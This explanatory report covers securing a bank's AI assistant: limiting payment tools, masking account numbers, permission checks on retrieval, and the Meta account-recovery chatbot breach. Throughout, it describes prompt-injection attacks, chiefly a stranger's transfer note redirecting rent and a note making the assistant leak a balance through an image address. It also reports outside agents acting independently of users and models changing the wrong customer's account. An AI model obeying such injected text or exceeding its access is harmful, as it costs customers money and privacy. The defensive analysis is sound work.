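In the rent case, the customer loses very little if the assistant can't make payments. The assistant explains that the salary arrived a day late and links to the ordinary payment screen, where the customer chooses the landlord from the saved payees. The link should open an empty form. If the assistant fills in the payee, the account number may again come from the stranger's note, and the customer might not check it.

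Withholding the payment tool also limits the damage from a successful injection. In Blue41's test, a thief would still have needed the customer's help. But if an assistant can make payments without a check, one note carrying a successful injection may be enough to steal money.

### Read-only access for customers' own agents

In October 2026, large US banks were weighing a similar limit for AI agents that customers bring from other companies. Unlike with its own assistant, a bank doesn't write these agents' instructions or control their tools, and it may see only a login that looks like the customer's.

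Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that major banks had found outside AI agents inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, though a spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting outside agents.

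Most banks had authorised read-only access for these agents or were moving towards it, and they already allow such access for budgeting apps such as Quicken. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) describes the plans as approved connections. Unlike a shared password, which gives the agent all of the customer's rights, an approved connection can identify the agent to the bank and limit it to read-only access.

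These decisions give limited support to keeping a bank's own assistant read-only. Many banks restrict outside agents partly because they can't tell whether the customer directed an action. This reason is much weaker for a bank's own assistant, because the bank can record its every message and tool call. But the executives also feared what an agent might do once it could move funds, and a bank's own assistant could make the same mistakes.

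### Leaks and lost services

Even without a payment tool, an assistant can leak data. A stranger could write a note instructing it to end its answer with an image whose web address contains the customer's balance. If the app loads the image automatically, the balance reaches the stranger's server. Costa and colleagues point out that even a web search can have effects that outsiders observe, and their rules stop an agent from sending messages that contain untrusted links. A bank therefore needs rules for a read-only assistant too, and it must still check whose records the assistant fetches, because a read-only assistant can show one customer another's balance.

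Information can also lead a customer to act, as the chatbot's advice did in the bunq case that Kifid decided.

The other objection is that customers want an assistant that does things for them. Starling and Revolut launched such assistants in 2026. According to Mills, the US banks that restrict outside agents expect customers to keep wanting them. If a bank's own assistant can't pay a bill, some customers may give their password to an agent that can. The bank would then have less control over the payment than if its own assistant had made it.

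A bank can withhold the power to pay from its assistant and still let it take other actions. Revolut's assistant can freeze a lost card, which protects the customer and is usually easy to undo, although a stranger could misuse this through a note and leave someone without a working card. Transfers between a customer's own accounts are riskier than they look. The money stays with the customer, but the bunq customer lost full access to their money through such a transfer.

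## Hiding account numbers from the model: what masking protects and what it costs

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent limit what an assistant can do with an account number. A bank can also keep the number out of the text the model reads. This protects the customer if the model's supplier stores that text, if somebody steals the bank's logs, or if a prompt injection makes the assistant repeat everything it has read.

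In the rent case, the model hardly needs account numbers. It can explain why the standing order failed using the balance, the amount and two dates. To pay the landlord, it has to identify one saved payee, and "payee 2" does this as well as an eighteen-character Dutch account number. Some tasks do depend on the digits, such as checking for a mistyped account number, but ordinary code can verify the number's built-in check digits more reliably than a language model can. The model mostly needs to tell accounts apart, because customers ask about "the account ending 4417".

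### Four ways to hide a number

Partial display keeps a few digits, usually the last four, and drops the rest. Nobody can recover the missing digits from the result alone, so a payment tool needs another way to find the account. A customer can usually recognise an account from four digits, but software can find more than one account that matches them. Among 50 saved payees with random endings, there is about a 12% chance that at least two share their last four digits.

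A bank can instead use random stand-ins and keep the real numbers in a token vault. For the landlord's account, this works as follows:

1. Code finds the account number in a record and sends it to the vault.
2. The vault looks for an existing stand-in. If there is none, it draws a random one, such as ACCT-7Q2M9X, checks that it isn't already in use and stores the pair in encrypted form.
3. Code puts the stand-in, instead of the number, into the model's text.
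4. When the model writes a tool call that contains the stand-in, the payment software asks the vault for the real number. The vault checks that this software may have it.

No formula connects the stand-in to the account number, so a thief can't use stolen stand-ins without access to the vault. But the vault holds all the numbers in one place, and no payment can go through when it is out of service.

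Format-preserving encryption doesn't need a table of pairs. It uses a secret key to turn sixteen digits into sixteen other digits, and the same key turns them back. This suits older banking software whose database fields accept only sixteen digits. Dworkin and Mouha (2025), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a draft from NIST, specify a method called FF1. It splits the digits into two parts, A and B, and repeats one step ten times. In simplified form, the step is:

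C = (A + F(K, T, i, B)) mod 10ᵐ, then A ← B and B ← C

F is a scrambling function built from AES, a standard encryption algorithm. K is the key, i is the round number and m is the number of digits in A. T is the tweak, an extra input that doesn't have to be secret. To decrypt, software runs the rounds in reverse order and subtracts instead of adding.

A keyed hash combines an account number with a secret key to produce a random-looking output of fixed length. The same account number always gives the same output under the same key, so the bank can see that two records concern one account without keeping the number in either. The bank can't turn the output back into the number, so it needs a separate table matching outputs to account numbers if the assistant is to make payments.

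### Reversing a hash by trying every number

An unkeyed hash protects an account number poorly because a thief can try every possible number. A Dutch account number has a country code, two check digits, four letters for the bank and ten further digits. The check digits follow from the rest, so each bank has at most 10¹⁰ possible numbers. A thief who has the hash of an account number can hash all of a bank's possible numbers and look for a match. This takes at most ten seconds at a billion hashes a second, a rate that a single modern graphics card can exceed.

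At that speed, a thief who knew none of the digits would need almost four months to try every sixteen-digit card number. But the first digits identify the issuing bank, and the last four often appear on receipts. If the thief knows the first six and the last four, only a million candidates remain, and trying them all takes a thousandth of a second.

A long secret key prevents this search, because the thief can't compute the hash of a guess without the key. The protection fails if the key leaks, or if the thief can get the bank's software to hash numbers the thief chooses and return the results.

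### How many digits to hide

The last digit of a 16-digit card number is a check digit calculated from the other fifteen, so when some digits are masked, only one in ten combinations of the hidden digits is valid.

| Visible digits of sixteen | Hidden digits | Combinations | Combinations that pass the card check | Meets NIST's draft minimum of 1,000,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six and last four | 6 | 10⁶ = 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Yes, exactly |
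| First eight and last four | 4 | 10⁴ = 10,000 | 1,000 | No |

With five attempts at the missing digits, a thief has a 0.005% chance of success in the first case and a 0.5% chance in the second.

If a bank encrypts the hidden digits with FF1 instead of deleting them, NIST's minimum number of possible inputs applies. The original standard, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2016), required at least 100 possible inputs and recommended a million. Researchers then found attacks that work on small sets of possible inputs, and the 2025 draft requires a million. A bank that wants to follow the draft can't leave the first eight and last four digits visible and encrypt only the other four, because four digits have only 10,000 possible values. It could instead replace the whole number with a random stand-in.

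The two texts also differ on which methods they approve. The 2016 standard, which NIST still lists as final, contains FF1 and FF3. The draft keeps FF1 but removes FF3, because a researcher found a weakness in how FF3 and its repaired version, FF3-1, use the tweak. The weakness doesn't affect FF1. Comments on Dworkin and Mouha's draft closed in April 2025, but it has no final version yet. A bank has little reason to build anything new with FF3, even though it remains in the final standard.

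Even with six hidden digits, a bank has to choose the tweak carefully. Dworkin and Mouha explain that in a database of 100 million cards, about 100 will share any given six middle digits. If the bank encrypts them all with the same tweak, their encrypted digits will also match, so a thief who learns the real digits of one card knows them for the others. The draft solves this by using the ten visible digits as the tweak. A thief who learns that 111111-770611-1111 stands for 111111-123456-1111 then learns nothing about the real digits behind 999999-770611-9999.

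### Card rules and data protection law

Businesses that handle payment cards have to follow PCI DSS, a card-industry security standard. It covers card numbers but not ordinary bank account numbers, so it wouldn't apply to the landlord's account number. Under version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, a business may show on a screen or on paper at most the digits that identify the issuer (six or eight) and the last four, except to people whose work requires more. Wherever it stores a card number, it must make the number unreadable by removing digits, encrypting it, hashing it or replacing it with a stand-in.

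Since 31 March 2025, any hash used for this purpose must use a key. A business that holds both a shortened and a hashed version of the same card number must also prevent anyone from combining them to reconstruct the number. Stand-ins can take some of a bank's systems outside the standard's scope, provided those systems cannot retrieve the real numbers, but the vault remains in scope.

The storage rule also covers an assistant's logs. If a customer types a full card number into the chat and the bank records the message, the bank has stored that number.

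The industry's guidance on AI adds little detail on masking. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) is for assessors who use AI to check a business's compliance, and it changes none of the standard's requirements. The council's *AI Principles Securing the Use of AI in Payment Environments* covers AI in payment systems, including agents that act on their own, but offers only high-level principles.

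Replacing account numbers with stand-ins is a form of pseudonymisation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The data no longer identify a particular person without additional information, which the bank keeps separately in a vault. The GDPR encourages pseudonymisation as a safeguard, but the data remain personal data for the bank because it holds the vault.

Masked data may not be personal data for the model's supplier. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that whether pseudonymised data are personal data for a recipient depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the person. A supplier may have no such means if it receives only one balance and a stand-in, but a month of dated purchases may well be enough to identify the customer. The court assessed the duty to disclose recipients from the position of the organisation that collects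 the data, so a bank can't leave the supplier out of its privacy notice just because it uses stand-ins.

### Fields and free text

Masking is most reliable in structured records. The payee's account number has its own field in a bank's database, so code can mask every number by replacing the field's contents. Masking is harder in free text, such as a transfer note, an uploaded invoice or a customer's message, because an account number can appear anywhere and software has to find it before replacing it.

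*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured how much such software misses. The main test used 1,000 synthetic documents in Russian and 1,000 in UK English, including contracts, business letters and medical summaries. The English documents averaged about 26 sensitive values each. Around 40% of the documents had typos, double spaces or unusual number formats. Beskorovainyi tested five existing tools and a simple set of patterns for numbers with check digits.

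The best existing tool for English, GLiNER Guard, left at least one whole value visible in 58% of documents. It missed international account numbers in 123 of the 1,000 documents and card numbers in 109. The best existing tool for Russian left a value visible in 61% of documents, partly because it doesn't look for organisation names.

The rates are high partly because small chances of a miss add up over many values, as they do over an attacker's repeated attempts. A tool that finds 99% of values, each independently of the others, would leave at least one value visible in 23% of documents with 26 values. A two-cent transfer with a short note is a small risk, but a request for three months of transactions adds dozens of notes to the text the model reads.

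GLiNER Guard left a value visible in 38% of the clean English documents and 86% of the messy ones. The simple patterns found 91% of English identifiers, but such patterns can miss numbers written in words. They can also miss a card number with one wrong digit because it fails the check, even though it still reveals the other fifteen digits.

Beskorovainyi also built a tool that combines the two strongest existing ones with additional rules. It masks any long run of digits and, once it has found a value, masks every other mention of it. This tool left a whole value visible in 0.2% of English documents and 0.3% of Russian ones. Those results are probably too favourable, because Beskorovainyi developed the tool on earlier documents from the same generator, and the tool and the generator share the code for check digits. On 553 identifiers from an outside dataset, the new tool found 552 and GLiNER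 Guard found 548, a much smaller gap than on the generated documents. Nobody has tested the new tool on real documents.

*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) also found that results depend on the text. Its system encrypts card and phone numbers with FF1. It replaces each name with a realistic one, chosen from a list using a keyed hash, and keeps a vault so that it can restore the original. On 10,000 documents from one dataset, the system detected 97.9% of sensitive values and changed 95.2% of those it detected. Most of the detected values it left unchanged were ages, times and incomplete dates.

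In a comparison on 1,000 of these documents, 2.9% of sensitive values reached the outside model, and none of the 63 card numbers did. On 664 user requests from another dataset, 27.0% of sensitive values reached it. Elmahallawy and colleagues attribute the remaining exposure mainly to values the detector missed.

A bank should therefore use fields wherever it can and leave out free text the task doesn't need. To answer a question about the rent, the tool could return dates, amounts and payees without any notes, which would also remove the stranger's instructions. When the customer asks what a transfer was for, the assistant needs the note, and some account numbers in these notes will get past the detector. The bank should also mask text before converting it into vectors for searching, since an attacker can sometimes recover the text from the vectors.

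### When the model changes a stand-in

The model also has to copy each stand-in correctly, or the bank's software can't put the real value back. Beskorovainyi had two small language models summarize and reply to each of 190 English documents, producing 760 answers. Gemma 4 altered 63 stand-ins and Qwen 3.5 altered two, often in ways as small as a missing bracket. The new tool allows for such changes, and it restored all but one of the stand-ins in the English answers.

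Russian was harder because names change their endings with their role in a sentence. The tool restored 94.6% of stand-ins for names, short of its 99% target, mostly because it produced wrong forms of surnames. A Polish bank might have the same difficulty with names, though not with account numbers.

The models also invented stand-ins that the tool had never issued. Qwen wrote 21 in its English answers and 85 in its Russian ones. Most of the examples Beskorovainyi examined were "[ORG_2]", in replies that referred to an organisation the document didn't name. An invented stand-in has no original value to restore, so a customer would see the bracketed label.

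A model may also leave a stand-in out of its answer. When Elmahallawy and colleagues tested three small models, the answers repeated between 42% and 80% of the stand-ins, and the software restored every one that was repeated. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, because a good summary can omit an account number.

Neither study tested whether the model confuses one placeholder with another, the error that matters most in a payment. Beskorovainyi's measure doesn't check whether a value returned to the right place, and Elmahallawy and colleagues didn't test tool calls. Suppose the landlord's account is [ACCOUNT_1] and a friend's is [ACCOUNT_2]. If the model writes [ACCOUNT_2] in the rent payment, the vault supplies the friend's real account number and the friend receives the rent.

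Long random stand-ins make this less likely, since a copying mistake will almost never produce another valid stand-in, though the model can still pick the wrong one from a list. Format-preserving encryption offers much less protection. Any sixteen digits decrypt to some other sixteen digits, so a copying mistake gives a different card number instead of an error. About one in ten of those numbers would pass the card-number checksum.

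A bank can tolerate small errors in placeholders when it restores the real values in replies, but not in tool calls. If a reply contains "ACCOUNT_1" without its brackets, treating it as the placeholder does little harm. The payment tool should accept only an exact match. The bank also has to restore the values in replies and approval screens after the model has finished, using code that the model can't influence.

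### Stand-ins that persist across conversations

If the vault always uses the same stand-in for the landlord's account, that stand-in will appear in conversations with all of the landlord's tenants who bank there. Anyone who reads the supplier's records can see that these conversations are connected. If one tenant types the landlord's name, the reader can attach the name to all of the conversations.

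Veil-Then-Reveal avoids this by deriving a new key for every session:

K_session = HKDF(K_master, session number)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another. The master key stays on the user's device, or in a bank's case would stay inside the bank. Because the session number changes each time, the landlord's account gets a different stand-in in each conversation, and the supplier can't match the stand-ins across conversations.

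Changing the stand-ins also causes problems. If the assistant keeps notes from earlier conversations, the stand-ins in them no longer match any account. Fraud investigators may need to see that forty customers have suddenly paid the same unfamiliar account. A bank can let them see this by giving its own fraud systems permanent stand-ins, while giving the outside model temporary ones. But temporary stand-ins won't prevent all linking, because a rent payment of 1,200 euros to the same city on the same day each month is recognisable without an account number.

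### What balances, shops and dates reveal

A bank's records can identify a customer even if every name and account number is missing. Dworkin and Mouha warn that removing personal details from a database doesn't guarantee anonymity, citing a study of card records, *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015). The shops and dates of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of the 1.1 million people in the study. Someone who sees a colleague buy lunch four times could know enough to find that colleague's transactions in such a dataset.

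Customers add details as they talk. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) describes a banking customer who gives their name, city, employer and income in separate messages. No single message looks dangerous, but the model receives the whole conversation, and together the messages describe one person.

CAMP keeps a list of the kinds of detail that have appeared and calculates a risk score:

score = Σ w(v) × (1 + 0.3 × d(v))

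Here w(v) is the weight of one kind of detail and d(v) is the number of other kinds in the same conversation. A name has a weight of 0.60 and a location 0.50, so the two together score 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43. If the customer then mentions their salary, with a weight of 0.60, the score rises to 1.7 × 1.6 = 2.72. Once the score reaches a threshold (2.0 in the main test), CAMP replaces the details throughout the conversation with realistic false ones. It blocks card and account numbers whatever the score.

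Panjwani tested CAMP on four invented conversations of seven to ten turns, one of them about finance. A tool that screened each message separately exposed three to six kinds of detail per conversation, while Panjwani reports that CAMP exposed none. That count can't include everything the supplier received, because CAMP sends messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold. In the general conversation, the score had reached 1.5 by turn 3, but CAMP didn't start replacing details until turn 5, when the earlier messages could already have been in the supplier's logs.

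False details can also make a bank's assistant give wrong answers. CAMP replaces a salary with another plausible figure. If a bank did the same with balances and payments, the model might be given a false balance of 1,900 euros for the day the rent was due and be unable to explain why the standing order failed.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drawback when GPT-4o-mini estimated the chance of a credit downgrade from transcripts of companies' calls with investors. Its estimates predicted downgrades better when it read the original transcripts than when it read anonymised ones. Numbers and the names of companies and people mattered more than places or other details. For example, a plan to dismiss 10,000 workers has different implications for a failing retailer than for a profitable technology company.

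About 41% of the loss occurred because the model no longer found the relevant passage or relied on a different one, and the rest because it cited the same passage but judged the risk differently. These were company transcripts, so the percentages don't apply to customer service. But an assistant that has to explain a payment also depends on amounts and names, so hiding those would harm its answers more than hiding account numbers.

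The bank can still send the model less data. For the failed standing order, it could supply two transactions and one day's balance instead of three months of history. It could also do the comparison in ordinary code and send the model only the result, that the account was 60 euros short.

### Payments made with a stand-in

Masking does little to stop the stranger in the rent case. The stranger's note contains an account number, which a good detector will replace with [ACCOUNT_3]. The model then reads that the landlord has changed banks and that the rent should go to [ACCOUNT_3]. If it follows the instruction, it writes a tool call for 1,200 euros to [ACCOUNT_3], the vault supplies the stranger's real account number, and the customer loses the rent.

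Stand-ins that look like real numbers create another danger, because an encrypted card or account number may happen to be someone else's real number. If the bank's software fails to decrypt it before calling the payment tool, the tool may accept it and pay the wrong person. With a stand-in that contains letters or brackets, the payment would fail instead.

The vault can help if it records where each number came from. It could then release to the payment tool only numbers that came from the customer's saved payees, the same kind of rule that CaMeL and FIDES apply to labelled values. [ACCOUNT_3] came from a note, so the payment would fail. The vault should also reject stand-ins from other conversations. Otherwise a customer who obtained another customer's stand-in could type it into the chat and ask for that account's balance.

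## Checking whose records the assistant may read or change

A customer who types another customer's account number into the chat should get nothing back, even if the number is real. Code on the bank's servers can check each record before it reaches the model and drop any the logged-in customer has no right to read. This is called retrieval-time authorisation. Ordinary code can do this well because every transaction belongs to an account and the bank knows who holds each account.

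The check does not stop the assistant from reading the stranger's note in the rent case. The note is part of the customer's own transaction history, which both the customer and an assistant acting for them may read.

### Why search returns other people's records

A tool can fetch one account's transactions by account number to find out why the standing order failed. Letters, uploaded documents and old chats are harder to fetch that way, so many assistants search them by meaning. Software cuts the documents into passages, called chunks. A model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The model also converts the customer's question into a vector, and the search returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to it.

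Nothing in this calculation depends on who owns a chunk. If a bank writes to every customer whose rent payment fails, the letters differ only in names, dates and amounts, and somebody else's letter can easily be the closest match. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define what a secure search should return instead:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the whole document store, d is one document, q is the question and u is the user. A document must score above the relevance threshold θ, and the policy P must permit this user to read it. A better search model helps only with the relevance condition.

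Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat tested the check in OGX, an open-source framework for AI agents. They set up fictional finance, engineering and legal tenants, which are groups that share a system but must not see each other's data. Each tenant had 100 documents of about 400 words each. They ran 300 ordinary questions and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user looking for engineering documents. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned any chunk the user had no right to see. Another 90 probes used prompt injection, for example by claiming a different role.

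The check reduced the share of cross-tenant probes that leaked data from 98–100% to zero. The researchers also compared running the model's tool calls in a client program, such as a phone app, with running them on a server.

| Where tool calls run | Permission check | Injection probes that leaked (of 90) | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Off | 72 (80.0%) | 3.6 seconds |
| Client | On | 0 | 3.4 seconds |
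| Server | Off | 56 (62.2%) | 7.5 seconds |
| Server | On | 0 | 6.4 seconds |

The high leak rate without the check is unsurprising, since the probes asked for documents that were in the store and the search had no rule excluding them. The injection result is more informative, because an attacker whose wording changes what the assistant searches for still can't change the policy.

The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it spent contacting the login server. Responses were faster with the check on, but only because the outside model's speed varied.

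When the client runs the tool calls, the zero result depends on the client using the search that checks access. A customer who modified the app could call a search without that check. A bank should therefore enforce the check on its servers, even though running the tool calls there took about three seconds longer in these tests.

Arceo and Narsing's guarantee depends on the login system identifying the right tenant, the ownership labels on documents being correct and permanent, and the database applying its filters correctly. It doesn't depend on the model withholding confidential data. The test covered only three departments, whereas a bank may have millions of customers, and zero leaks in 300 probes can't rule out a rare fault.

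### Leaving the check to the model

If the search can fetch any customer's records and only the system prompt tells the model to discuss the logged-in customer's, a mistake or a prompt injection could bring other customers' data into a reply, because that data is already in the model's input. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that authorisation must stay outside the model and be deterministic, so that the same request always gets the same decision.

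Recent models are fairly good at checking permissions, but not good enough for a bank. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) includes 12 tasks in which a rule determines what an agent may read. GPT-6.2 Astra read something prematurely in 13.9% of runs on these tasks, and in none when it had a checklist to follow. This improvement wasn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, so the checklist may not always prevent premature reads.

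A separate model can also act as the filter. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 389 questions about spells in the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Each user had a role, such as wizard, and could ask only about that role's spells. A language model screened both the questions and the answers. The paper compared this model with a static filter, which matched the user's role against labels on the documents.

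The best model made the right decision for 85% of questions, compared with 91% for the static filter. Their F1 scores, which combine missed violations and false alarms, were 0.89 and 0.93. The recall figures imply that the model let through about 9% of the forbidden questions and the static filter about 2%.

A stronger model might do better than the small ones tested, but the static filter would probably do better at a bank too. Some of the filter's errors occurred because the model answered using information about the game from its training data, which would not include a customer's balance.

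Safety training doesn't replace the access check. Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that training and injection detection can reduce harm once text reaches the model, but can't by themselves prevent attackers from extracting private records.

### Filtering after the search

OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to using its permission software with AI search, describes a common arrangement in which the search picks candidate documents, code checks each one against the user's permissions, and only the permitted ones reach the model. A bank can add this check to an existing search without rebuilding its database.

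This works badly in a large shared store. Arceo and Narsing had a search fetch five times as many chunks as it needed and then removed those that belonged to other tenants. They measured recall, the share of the correct chunks that the search found, for the top five results:

- 1.000 with 100 chunks in the store
- 0.100 with 1,000 chunks
- 0.010 with 10,000 chunks
- 0.002 with 50,000 chunks

Other tenants' chunks filled the list of candidates, so the filter had almost nothing left to pass on. No data leaked, but a bank's assistant with the same problem would tell customers it couldn't find letters they had received. Fetching more candidates wouldn't solve this, because if a million customers have nearly identical letters, the search might have to fetch hundreds of thousands to reach the right one.

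Late filtering also copies other people's records from the database into the bank's other software, where a bug or a log could expose them. *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites a finding that late filtering exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, but Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with it. The 86.1% probably counts text that the search fetched before the filter ran, which would make the two results compatible.

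### Filtering inside the database query

A database can instead apply the permission rule during the search, so that other customers' records never leave it. In simplified form, a query for letters about the rent might be:

```
SELECT text FROM letters
WHERE account IN (accounts this customer may read)
ORDER BY distance_from_question
LIMIT 5;
```

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared such a query with a split system, in which application code combined search results from one table with permission data from another. In a test with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants, the split system leaked in 2 of 1,000 queries, while the single query never leaked. The single query was also faster, typically taking 0.46 milliseconds instead of 1.77 for a search limited to one tenant and certain categories.

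The 0.2% doesn't show how often real systems leak, because the simulation included filter bugs on purpose. The filter Budigi and Sirigiri show is a condition in the query, so a programmer who writes another query can leave it out, despite their claim that nobody can forget the filter in their design.

Row-level security avoids this by attaching the rule to the table. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, part of the manual for a widely used database, explains that a policy restricts, for each user, which rows ordinary queries can return, add, change or delete. The rule applies even if the programmer who wrote the query never thought about permissions. A policy for the table of letters, adapted from an example in Compile N Run's *PostgreSQL Row Level Security*, might be:

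```
CREATE POLICY own_letters ON letters
USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::INTEGER);
```

Before each query, the bank's code sets `app.customer_id` to the logged-in customer's number, and the database returns only the rows with that number. Arenadata's *Row security policies* shows with an example that if a programmer turns row security on but forgets to write a policy, an ordinary user gets no rows. The customer then gets no answer, which is better than exposing another customer's records.

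Some PostgreSQL users bypass the policies, including administrators with full rights and, normally, the table's owner. If the assistant's software connects as the owner, the policy above has no effect, so the software needs its own database account with fewer rights. The model also shouldn't write its own database commands on that connection, since one of them could change `app.customer_id`. The bank's code must also reset that value whenever it reuses a connection for another customer.

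A search that filters records in the query can still miss some that match. Large stores often use approximate indexes, which save time by comparing the question with only some of the vectors. pgvector, the extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, scans such an index first and filters afterwards, according to pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans*. A request for five letters might therefore return only one. Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can keep scanning until it has enough results or reaches a limit.

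Arceo and Narsing say that databases that filter during the search, including pgvector, keep full recall. This depends on the type of index, so a bank should test its own setup. A private customer probably has only a few hundred chunks. The database can find these with an ordinary index on the account number and then compare each one with the question. PostgreSQL's *pgvector 0.8.0 released* recommends avoiding the approximate index where another is as fast, because a search without it misses nothing.

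### Separate stores

A bank could also keep each customer's records in a separate store, which can protect against faults in the database itself. *On pgvectorscale and hybrid search without an Elasticsearch sidecar* describes a flaw in pgvector that could leak data from other tables while the database built an index. Version 0.8.2 fixed it in February 2026. A filter in the query wouldn't have stopped such a leak, and neither would separate tables in one database.

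Separate stores are expensive, however. Arceo and Narsing point out that if every tenant has its own copy of the whole system, the cost grows with the number of tenants rather than with use. A bank could share the language model and separate only the data, but it would still have to back up and update millions of small stores. Code also has to open the right store for each request, so misidentifying the customer would still expose the wrong records. It makes more sense to separate a few large groups, such as private customers and companies, and use row-level security within each.

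### Taking the customer's identity from the login

The permission check is only as good as the customer number it uses. When a customer logs in, the bank's server starts a session and stores the customer's number with it. Each later message arrives with a session identifier, which the server uses to look up the number. The model should have no part in this. Compare two versions of a tool:

```
get_transactions(customer_id, from_date, to_date)
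get_transactions(from_date, to_date)
```

In the first version, the model fills in the customer number. It could copy a number from the customer's message or from a stranger's note, or get the number wrong. In the second, the server adds the customer number from the session after the model has written the tool call. A customer who types "I'm customer 48213" changes the text the model reads but not the customer number in the session.

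The model still has to choose some details, such as which of the customer's three accounts to read. Code can check that choice against the list of accounts the customer holds.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle of least privilege to such details as well as to which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, how much data comes back and what rights a helper agent receives. For example, when the assistant looks into the failed standing order, the tool shouldn't return the customer's address or phone number. A manipulated request may still lead the software to grant too much.

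### Two customers with the same name

Sometimes a bank has to find the records of a customer who hasn't logged in, for example because they have lost their phone. The assistant may have only a name and a postcode to search with, and two customers can share both.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, using tau-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve the customers of an online shop. Its lookup tool returns the first customer whose name and postcode match. For 87 tasks, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person asking for help. Thirteen models attempted every task with several versions of the tool. In the results below, the simulated customer knew their street address and gave it when asked.

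| What the lookup tool does | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the only match (no second customer) | – | – | 66.0% |
| Returns the first match, which is the wrong customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Returns both matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns both, with streets partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Asks for the street and compares it on the server | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

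Two of the newest models available in October 2026 had the same problem, changing the wrong account in about one in five conversations when the tool returned the wrong customer first.

Zhao and colleagues show why a better model can't solve this alone. If everything the agent can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, then, until the agent asks a question:

P(acts | one match) = P(acts | two matches)

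An agent could ask for more details every time, but it would also question customers whose names are unique. In a separate experiment with tasks such as cancelling a flight, three of the newest models never acted when the tool reported two matches. When the tool returned one match and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93–100% of runs.

Returning both customers' accounts reduces mistakes but shows the model another customer's data. Hiding part of the street didn't fully solve this. The agents read the options aloud so the customer could choose, and in 63.7% of the relevant conversations they named the other customer's street. The most successful tool returned neither account until the customer gave a street, and then returned only the matching account.

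Its zero results follow from its design, and the simulated customers told the truth. Zhao and colleagues warn that the tool would answer anyone who knows a customer's street, including neighbours and former partners. A bank can use the street to identify the likely customer, but it still has to authenticate the person asking before the assistant reads or changes anything.

A similar lookup problem can occur when a logged-in customer makes a payment. If the customer has saved two payees under their landlord's name, the tool should return both so that the assistant can ask which one to pay. Showing both reveals nothing new to the customer, because they are on the customer's own list.

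### Meta's support assistant and the unchecked email address

In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts because Meta's software didn't check the email address they supplied. They asked the chatbot in High Touch Support, Meta's AI-assisted account recovery system, to link an email address they controlled to somebody else's account, and then reset the password. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, says they first used a VPN to make their location appear to match the account owner's region.

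The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images appeared on the Obama White House account and that of a senior US Space Force official. Meta told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 20,225 people. This Week in Security, citing that notice, reported that the attackers could see these people's dates of birth, contact information and direct messages.

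A Meta lawyer wrote that the chatbot "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path, according to Devitt (2026) in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*. The lawyer said that, because of the bug, the system didn't properly check whether the email address in a reset request matched the one on the account. Meta said it would fix this check before relaunching the chatbot and review similar recovery processes on its other platforms, according to GB News' *'Massive exploit' of Meta AI chatbot*.

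Meta's explanation is plausible, but the chatbot still mattered because it gave attackers an easy way to reach the faulty code. A more cautious model might have refused some of their requests, but it couldn't have determined who owned an email address unless software compared the address with the account's records.

BHRRC's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* reports that Meta said in March its AI support system could prevent takeovers by detecting suspicious combinations of changes, such as a new location followed by a new password. This is useful, but it can't replace checking who owns the account.

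Account recovery is hard to protect because the person asking can't log in, so the server has no session to identify them by. The assistant can offer to send a recovery link to the address already on file, which helps only someone who controls that address. If the customer has lost access to it, the bank needs to verify their identity another way, outside the chat.

The assistant also doesn't need permission to change every record it can read. PostgreSQL lets a bank write separate rules for the rows a user can see and the rows they can modify. The assistant could then read the customer's email address to tell them where a code will arrive, but not change the address.

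### Recovering text from stored vectors

A stolen search index can reveal customers' letters even if it contains only vectors. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that use a trained decoder, such as Vec2Text, to turn a vector back into text. In one study they cite, the recovered text scored 83 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches the original. Encrypting the vectors in a way that still allowed searching reduced the score to 12.

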